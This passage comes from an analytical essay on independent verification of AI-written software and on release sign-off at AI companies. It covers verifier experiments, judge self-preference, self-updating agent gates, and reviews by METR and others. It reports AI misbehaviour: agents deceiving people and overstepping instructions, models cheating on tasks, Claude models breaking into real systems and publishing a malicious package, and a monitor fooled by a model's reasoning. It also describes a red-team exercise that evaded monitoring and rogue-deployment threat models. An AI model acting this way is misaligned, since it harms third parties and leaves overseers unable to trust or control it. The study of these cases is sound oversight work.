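3. **Specification before code.** The verifier writes its first tests before it sees the program.
4. **Verify, do not repair.** The verifier demonstrates faults and leaves the fixing to the builder.
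5. **Explicit residual uncertainty.** The verifier reports what it did not check, and a human decides on the release.

They also adapt the engineers' three kinds of independence. A technically independent verifier does not share the builder's conversation or reasoning. Managerial independence requires that the software running the builder cannot start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence replaces financial independence. A verifier whose instructions or training reward it for a passing result has the same incentive as the builder.

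The process starts with a Verification Contract, which states what the software must guarantee. For a service that stores documents, one guarantee might be that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether through a direct link, a search or an export. The contract also sets out what evidence would support the guarantee and lists questions that the specification leaves open, such as whether an administrator may read everything. An agent can draft the contract, but a human approves it before any code exists, so the builder cannot redefine success to match what it built.

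In Phase A the verifier sees the specification, the contract and the names of the functions it can call, but not the code inside them. It then writes and freezes its tests. In Phase B it reads the code and may add tests but not alter the frozen ones. It also makes mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate errors, and writes more tests if the existing tests miss those errors. The builder gets a limited number of rounds to repair any faults the verifier demonstrates.

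The final report gives a result for each requirement. In Sion and April's example, the guarantees about documents hold, but a payment request that timed out and ran again charged the customer twice. The report also notes that nobody tested simultaneous retries on several servers, and it recommends blocking the release. It gives no overall trust score, because nobody has an evidence-based way to combine such different results into one number.

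### The experiment with 46 planted faults

Sion and April tested part of this design on three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first themselves and had models from Mistral and Qwen write the other two. The services had 46 planted faults. To make each fault, a correct program was changed slightly so that it still passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

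The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote each service and its tests five times. The verifier was either the same model in a new conversation with no access to the builder's, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sion and April registered their two main hypotheses before the runs. They counted how many planted faults each set of tests detected, and how often a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked a correct program.

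| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Correct programs blocked, as run | Blocked after correcting the test software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, fresh context, Phase A only | 90.6% | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, fresh context, Phase B only | 93.7% | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Same model, fresh context, both phases | 95.4% | 14 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
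| Another provider's model, both phases | 85.1% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The fresh-context verifier's advantage over the builder is statistically significant (p = 0.006) but depends on few faults. The verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. On the equipment service, the two caught the same faults.

The builder's typical omission was a test for a subtle rule it had coded correctly. For example, the payment service had to recognise a repeated payment by the same user even after they had logged out and in again. The builder's program did this every time. But when the researchers planted faults that tied payment records to a login session instead of a user, the builder's tests missed them all ten times, while the fresh-context verifier caught them six times out of ten.

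Some of the improvement may have come from extra work. The two-phase verifier used about 126,000 tokens (chunks of text that models process) per service beyond the builder's work, and it could study mutants that its tests had missed. The builder got no such second round. Phase A involved no mutants and still reached 90.6%, so a fresh reading of the specification probably helped, but it also used an extra 67,000 tokens. Giving the builder the same number of extra tokens would have made the comparison fairer.

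The result for the other provider's model is also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 detected 13 faults less often than the fresh-context Claude verifier and none more often. But the study compared only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of changing provider from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens. A company should not assume that switching provider improves a check, but these results don't rule it out.

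### A broken gate and 15 correct programs

Many releases were blocked because of a defect in the researchers' own test software, which called every test without arguments. Some of the verifiers' tests needed arguments because they ran the same check on several inputs. These tests crashed on every program, including the correct reference version, and the software recorded each crash as a failed test. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had first counted as invalid.

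A builder exposed the defect by disputing the test failures. It replied that the tests were being called without their arguments, and it left its correct program unchanged. This is a good reason to let builders dispute evidence, and to show the signatory the dispute as well as the "block" verdict.

Correcting the defect did not change the conclusions about detection, but the two-phase gate still blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. Only 0.7% of its tests were really wrong. Even so, if a verifier writes 100 tests and each has an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about half the time:

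1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50.

A gate that requires every test to pass becomes more likely to block a good program as the verifier becomes more thorough, unless someone removes the bad tests.

The study cannot show whether the gate would stop a bad program, because all 15 of the builder's final programs were correct. It measured detection only on planted faults. It also gave the verifiers the specification directly and produced no contracts or reports, so it did not test the parts of the framework that involve a human.

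### When the mistakes are real

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to review finished changes to real software projects. Each model reviewed 2,180 changes, half of them wrong, written by all ten models. It could run the code and write tests before deciding. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

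Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong changes. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% of wrong changes and about 92% of correct ones. If one change in five is wrong, the share of wrong changes among those it approves is

(0.2 × 0.77) / (0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.922) ≈ 17%,

so its approval tells the signatory very little.

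The OpenAI models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong changes but only 37–52% of other models' wrong changes. They also rejected about half of the other models' correct changes, so they were stricter with other models' work without being much better at telling right from wrong. This weakens the case for using a different model as the checker.

These results are compatible with Sion and April's. Every set of tests in Sion and April's study caught most of the planted faults, so most of those faults were fairly easy to find. Cuadron and Gupta instead used mistakes in work that an agent had already submitted as finished. Planted faults may therefore make AI witnesses look better than they would be in practice.

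A reliable outside check helped more. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents projects of 20 consecutive requests, each building on the last, and checked the work with hidden tests written by the projects' original developers. Without feedback from the tests, the agents completed 51% of the projects. When they were told that a request had failed and given one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. For two models, the researchers also named the failing tests, and one round of this helped about as much as three rounds of reporting only that the request had failed. This supports Sion and April's choice to give the builder a specific failure to reproduce.

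False alarms did little damage in these projects. Wrongly rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the completion rate by at most two points, because the agents almost never broke code that already worked. An AI witness that is often wrong may therefore be acceptable if its objection only triggers another review, but it is much less acceptable if its approval allows the release to proceed.

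### Do models favour their own answers?

In the running example, someone has to decide whether each of the candidate model's replies complied with a harmful request. With thousands of replies, another model usually makes these decisions, often one closely related to the candidate.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written which. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

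Hiding which model wrote each answer did not remove the bias, and revealing it reduced the bias by about 0.09 places. The models were probably responding to style or to shared ideas about what a good answer contains. Doctors had not finished their own review, so the outside models may sometimes have been the ones that were wrong. Still, a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will tend to write that dose and then approve it, just as different models that share an error will tend to approve it in each other's work.

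*Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude models rated a transcript more highly when told that Claude had written it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This suggests that the label has little effect on these models' ratings, but a test that changes only the label would miss most of the bias that Ansari and colleagues found.

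*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, by contrast found no strong sign that leading models favoured their own families when grading responses that included their own. Ranking eight decent medical answers depends more on taste than deciding whether a response is acceptable, which may explain the difference. A developer can check its own grader for favouritism by having people score a sample of the same responses.

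### How Anthropic uses Claude to check Claude

Anthropic has used its models in several parts of its own safety testing, some of which the outside evaluator METR discusses in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In one test, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behaviour when asked to monitor another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but relied largely on the previous model, Opus 4.5, to grade the results. Opus 4.6 was therefore not grading itself, but any blind spot the two models shared would have affected both the behaviour and the grade.

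METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour was very low. But it recommended using several different models for important reviews, such as scans of training tasks for incentives to seek power, and ideally having people check the models' judgements. The aim was to reduce the risk of models colluding or a single system missing something important.

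Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, under time pressure. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the model's system card, quotes Anthropic's admission of a "potential risk" that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure that measures it. The model could also do damage by mistake. An ordinary bug made Sion and April's gate block nearly every correct program, and a bug that passed every program would have been harder to notice.

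The practice continued with later models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of that model's evaluators came from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some of Anthropic's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

In one of its risk assessments, Anthropic considers how a model might insert security holes or try to influence decisions if powerful organisations let AI write large amounts of critical code. The company rates the overall risk as very low, but higher than for its previous models. The assessment deliberately excludes unintentional mistakes, so a signatory needs separate evidence about them. Cuadron and Gupta found that reviewers were bad at catching this kind of mistake.

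### Agents that update themselves

An agent that proposes a change to itself is the builder of a new release candidate, and it may do this several times a day. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) separates proposing an update from validating it, authorising it and deciding which users receive it. Several researchers have designed gates with similar separations, but few have tested them on real agents.

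Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the most detailed rules. Once the agent has proposed an update, nobody may change it. A separate process tests it on fresh tasks, and the agent adopts it only if it

- improves at least one chosen goal by a meaningful amount,
- makes no protected ability worse by more than a set margin, and
- passes every mandatory check, such as limits on which tools the agent may use.

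The update then goes to a small share of users first. The protected abilities have to hold up against a fixed reference version, because small losses accumulate. If each update could score one point lower than the last, 20 updates could lower the score by 20 points without breaking the rule.

These guarantees need a lot of data. Lonkar relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes very little about how scores vary. To be 95% confident that the true change in a score is no more than five points below the measured one, it requires about

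2 × ln(20) / 0.05² ≈ 2,400

fresh tasks. Measuring the grader's own bias to the same precision takes four times as many, and the framework asks for that with every update. Lonkar has tried the method only in a statistical simulation, with no real agent.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) did use a real model, though a small one with a narrow job. The model read an engineering requirement and proposed which sensor to use and which direction counted as positive. A separate program with fixed rules released the plan only if both choices followed from the text. On 22 tasks that had no valid answer, the model invented a plan 21 times, and the program rejected all 21. None of the 83 plans the program released was wrong, although a later trial produced one wrong release in 146.

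However, the gate released the same 83 plans when İşcan removed the model. The fixed rules stopped the model's inventions, but they were so strict that the model contributed nothing to the output. The model also did not update itself, so the experiment supports separating proposals from releases but does not show that the separation works for self-updating agents.

In *AgentDevel*, Zhang (2026) ran the whole update cycle with a real agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The release gate checks which individual tasks change from pass to fail, because an update that fixes ten tasks and breaks six still raises the average. The agent's success rate on one set of programming tasks doubled, from 11% to 22%. But the same model diagnosed the failures and proposed the updates, and the gate reused the tasks used to develop the agent. Zhang kept a fresh set of tasks for one final test, but separated the steps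 more than the parties carrying them out.

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 adopted six changes to itself in ten rounds without seeing any scores on the tasks it was meant to improve at. This stops the scores from becoming a target, but it also means nobody has independent evidence of improvement when the agent adopts a change.

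A gate also has limits that more data will not remove. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposals can depend on the gate's decision, any fully automatic gate must sometimes be wrong. In a simple version of the argument, an update predicts the gate's verdict on itself and works well only if the gate will reject it. Accepting the update means adopting a bad one, and rejecting it means missing a good one. The proof allows for programs far stranger than a real update, so it does not establish how often practical gates fail. It does support keeping the gate's workings away from the agent. *L3M* (2026) similarly requires someone other than the agent to hold the evaluation criteria, since the agent could otherwise raise its score by editing them.

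*Masked Erosion* (2026) describes a problem that arises when two safeguards block the same harm. An update that deletes one of them leaves the safety score unchanged, so the gate accepts it and the agent loses its backup. A list of safeguards that no update may remove without a human's approval would prevent this.

### What is left for the human

A signatory who cannot read the code can still read the contract. Sion and April point out that the contract's length grows with the number of requirements and risks, while the code may grow much faster. The signatory can also read the disputed tests. In their study, doing so would have revealed most of the programs that were wrongly blocked.

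A person can also read some of the raw evidence. Suppose an AI grader labels thousands of the candidate's replies as refusals, and 5% of those labels are wrong. A person who reads 60 of those replies at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), and at a minute each, this takes an hour. Finding one would be enough reason to stop relying on the grader's count until someone has looked further.

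Dykstra argues that partial understanding is unavoidable and asks what would make it accountable. The people in charge need to know the limits and assumptions of their understanding, be able to inspect the evidence, and see what remains unknown. Someone must be responsible, be able to intervene, and keep all this up to date as the system changes. One of his proposed tests is how quickly people find out that an assumption behind an approval no longer holds. If an agent updates itself every day and the signatory reviews it every month, the approval could be out of date for weeks.

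None of these sources tested whether such arrangements help people make better release decisions, and Sion and April call for a study of this. Their experiment does suggest that humans should keep the job of looking for questions the agents miss. The fresh-context verifier raised at least one open question in 91% of the Phase A runs, including whether the payment service should accept an empty reference number, but no agent in any condition asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

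## Who checks and who signs at the leading AI companies?

The signatory in the running example blocked a release. Whether anyone at a real AI company can do the same depends mostly on the safety policy the company wrote for itself. These policies focus on the most severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, so a chatbot can have serious faults that they do not cover.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The other three rows of the table come from frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta published in 2025, and some details may have changed since.

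| Company | Who writes and reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who oversees or can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts write it; colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear afterwards; in one case both must approve |
| OpenAI | Internal teams write it; the Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation | OpenAI's leadership | A board committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it |
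| Google DeepMind | Internal teams write a safety case | An internal council, which must find the safety case adequate | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Internal teams assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed | A leadership team | Not specified |

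At every company in the table, the company's own employees make the release decision, and no outside reviewer can block it. The person responsible is easier to identify at some companies than at others. Anthropic's policy assigns the decision to two people, and OpenAI's "leadership" means the chief executive or someone he designates. Google DeepMind relies on a council and Meta on a leadership team, which makes it harder to hold any one person responsible.

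### Anthropic's two signatories

Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report, which describes how dangerous the company's models are, what safeguards they have and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues then look for weak reasoning and missing evidence. The draft and their criticism go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. These two decide whether the report is good enough and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect most of the board.

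This arrangement has several features of a good signature. The signatories are identifiable, they see the criticism along with the draft, and the people above them see it too. But both signatories are close to the builder. The Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder. He wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that he leads much of the company's safety work, so he is probably approving reports that his own staff helped to write. Amodei, another co-founder, runs the company that plans to sell the model.

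The board and the Trust must explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because the argument would justify almost any release if the industry were reckless enough. The policy does not specify who decides whether a case relies heavily on this argument, so the two executives probably will.

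A Risk Report is a periodic review of Anthropic's models rather than an approval of a single release candidate. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all the models in public use on a chosen date and some internal ones. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model much more capable than those it has already analysed.

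Some of the policy's other protections could matter more than the signatures. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, so many colleagues could notice if an executive approved a misleading one. Staff can report violations anonymously, and any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer goes to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

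The signatories can also propose changes to the rules they apply, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the rules between February and July 2026. The February rewrite dropped an earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

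The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model. Those sacrifices are evidence about the present executives, but they are less reassuring about what the policy would require of their successors.

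### OpenAI's advisers

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company reviews one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards, then judges the residual risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

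Separating advice from authority in this way frees the advisers from having to defend a launch date, but it also leaves them unable to stop a launch. Their advice will count for more if a leader who rejects it has to give written reasons to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also described reviews at earlier points. A model starts in a sealed-off research environment, moves to internal use under close monitoring, and is finally released to the public. It needs a safety review before each move. The Safety Advisory Group may look at the result, under the board committee's oversight, but this does not appear to be automatic.

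The earlier reviews are needed because a release gate cannot prevent harm that a model causes while the company is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI treats a full safety case for training as a goal to work towards. It also paused its largest planned run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Pausing an expensive run is better evidence that a company's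 checks work than its reporting structure is.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in an account published that May. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had no measurements to support the testers' concern. The company launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

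The evidence in favour of the update was weaker than it seemed. OpenAI had used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, then tested the update partly by asking whether users liked it. Flattery would improve both the training reward and the test result, so this was a common-mode failure. Only the testers, who used a different method, noticed a possible problem.

Still, overruling the testers was an easier mistake to make than it looks now, because they had complained about tone and style and had not specifically warned of sycophancy. If a company cancelled a launch every time someone found the model slightly odd, it would release very little. A better rule would have been to delay the update for a few days while someone turned the complaint into a test, for example by giving the old and new versions 200 bad plans and counting how many each one praised.

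The update also fell outside the dangers that the Preparedness Framework mainly covers, so the advice OpenAI overruled did not come from the Safety Advisory Group. In its account, OpenAI wrote that "we" decided, without naming anyone. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user data look good.

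### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a published report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR, a non-profit, began its official review the next day, when the model was already in public use. METR read an unredacted copy of the report and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions.

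METR agreed with the overall conclusion but was much less satisfied with some of the supporting claims. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests. METR was uncertain, partly because the model could probably tell many of the tests were artificial. People had also seen the model misbehave in minor ways that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

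METR also objected to a survey. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 staff members thought that Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher. At first, three had said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Anthropic may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but METR pointed out that the follow-up might also have put pressure on them. Even 16 immediate and independent answers of "no" would be thin evidence. If the 16 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, up to

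1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%

of their colleagues could still disagree, with 95% confidence. And a researcher's opinion about what a model can do is not a test of the model.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The review therefore improved the evidence, but it came too late to affect the launch. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that was not available to anyone signing off before the launch.

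A second review, by METR in May, was harsher. Anthropic's February Risk Report had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had again relied on a small staff survey, and had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because its own tests suggested that the model was not capable of such work and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field.

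This matters to a signatory even though Anthropic's conclusion survived. The next conclusion could be wrong, and a signatory could not detect the error from an argument that would have led to the same verdict either way. Under the UK nuclear regulator's two-leg rule, METR's stronger evidence could not have made up for the weakness of Anthropic's.

### Who decides when a review is compulsory?

METR reviewed these reports at Anthropic's invitation. The policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand a review at any time.

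The test for redactions is fairly robust, because the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the cuts are serious enough to meet it. The test for capability is less robust, because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further.

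By November 2026 Anthropic was close to that threshold. After 11 weeks of studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

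McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to tell by how much. He promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy. He accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the danger that METR was measuring. But the public most needs a reviewer who has seen everything when such details have to be withheld.

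Anthropic adjusted the threshold in July to clarify that a steady pace of progress would not cross it, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The company argued, reasonably, that a steady trend might well continue instead of accelerating, and it published both the change and the reason. But the executives who propose where to set the threshold also judge whether a model has crossed it.

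### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored the models.

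METR examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The agents could do software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were worse at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it robust enough to survive a serious effort to shut it down.

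A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes. This kind of result is hard to get from outside the company, because outsiders can read descriptions of the monitors but can't try to break them.

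The study covered whole companies and was not tied to a launch. This approach fits the risk because a model can do damage inside a company months before outsiders can use it. METR negotiated more freedom than in its earlier reviews, and no participant could veto the report.

But each company could leave the study at any point before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers of a reassuring report therefore could not tell whether a company had withdrawn because it disliked its private results. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

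METR said it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. This dependence affected the design of the study and smaller decisions. In some cases, METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question. Each of those decisions may have been correct, but the worry is that they would all tend to favour the companies.

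### The Claude incidents

The best example of what an outside inquiry can add came before the inquiry published anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

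Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then agreed to an independent investigation by METR. While collecting the transcripts METR would need, Anthropic noticed a set its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model whose sabotage risk METR reviewed in February and March. Anthropic did not yet know about the incident, so METR could not have taken it into account. This does not overturn METR's conclusion, because the incident happened to an early version in a test, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no worse than the others. But a reviewer who works from the builder's files will miss any incident the builder has not found.

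Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It admitted that what Claude wrote was not enough to support such strong claims about what Claude believed. One of the company's new monitors also relied too much on what the model wrote. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

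Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown that any of its models would behave this badly. An outside partner had built all four faulty exercises, so its involvement had not provided an independent check on the set-up.

METR's agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks. Both must agree to any extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

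### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with the access of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor than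 an independent checker.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, with access to a few models, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. Transluce says this is not the kind of access an employee has. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, but Transluce controls the text of its report and will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board.

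That last route to the committee may be the most valuable of these terms. In the Nimrod and Thiokol cases, bad news didn't reach the senior people who needed it. Here the witness can report it directly to people who oversee the final decision, even if the company cuts it from the public version.

Apollo Research's six people can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They can publish what they learn from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, they can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

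Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a company under investigation should not have the final say over so much of the investigation. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

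OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI said it fired the three for inappropriately sharing information with an outside safety project, and suggests that the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from speaking openly.

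OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the promise, because employees can normally read the company's messages and speak freely to colleagues. But OpenAI has the better argument on whether the pilots are worth doing, because six people for four months is a large improvement on what the Hugging Face investigators had. They spent only six days on site, in three visits, and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

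### Timing, money and choice of reviewer

The table compares the terms of the main outside reviews. METR described one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), as relatively lightweight.

| Review | Timing | What the reviewers could see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | After release | The unredacted report and answers to questions | Redaction and veto |
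| METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | Not tied to a release | Internal models, their reasoning and private information | Redaction and silent exit, but no veto |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic (October 2026) | About two months after the report it reviewed | The internal Risk Report only | Redaction and veto |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Nearly four months after the date of the models it covered | The private report and extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose |
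| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | Not tied to a release | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Redaction; no results about internal-only models |

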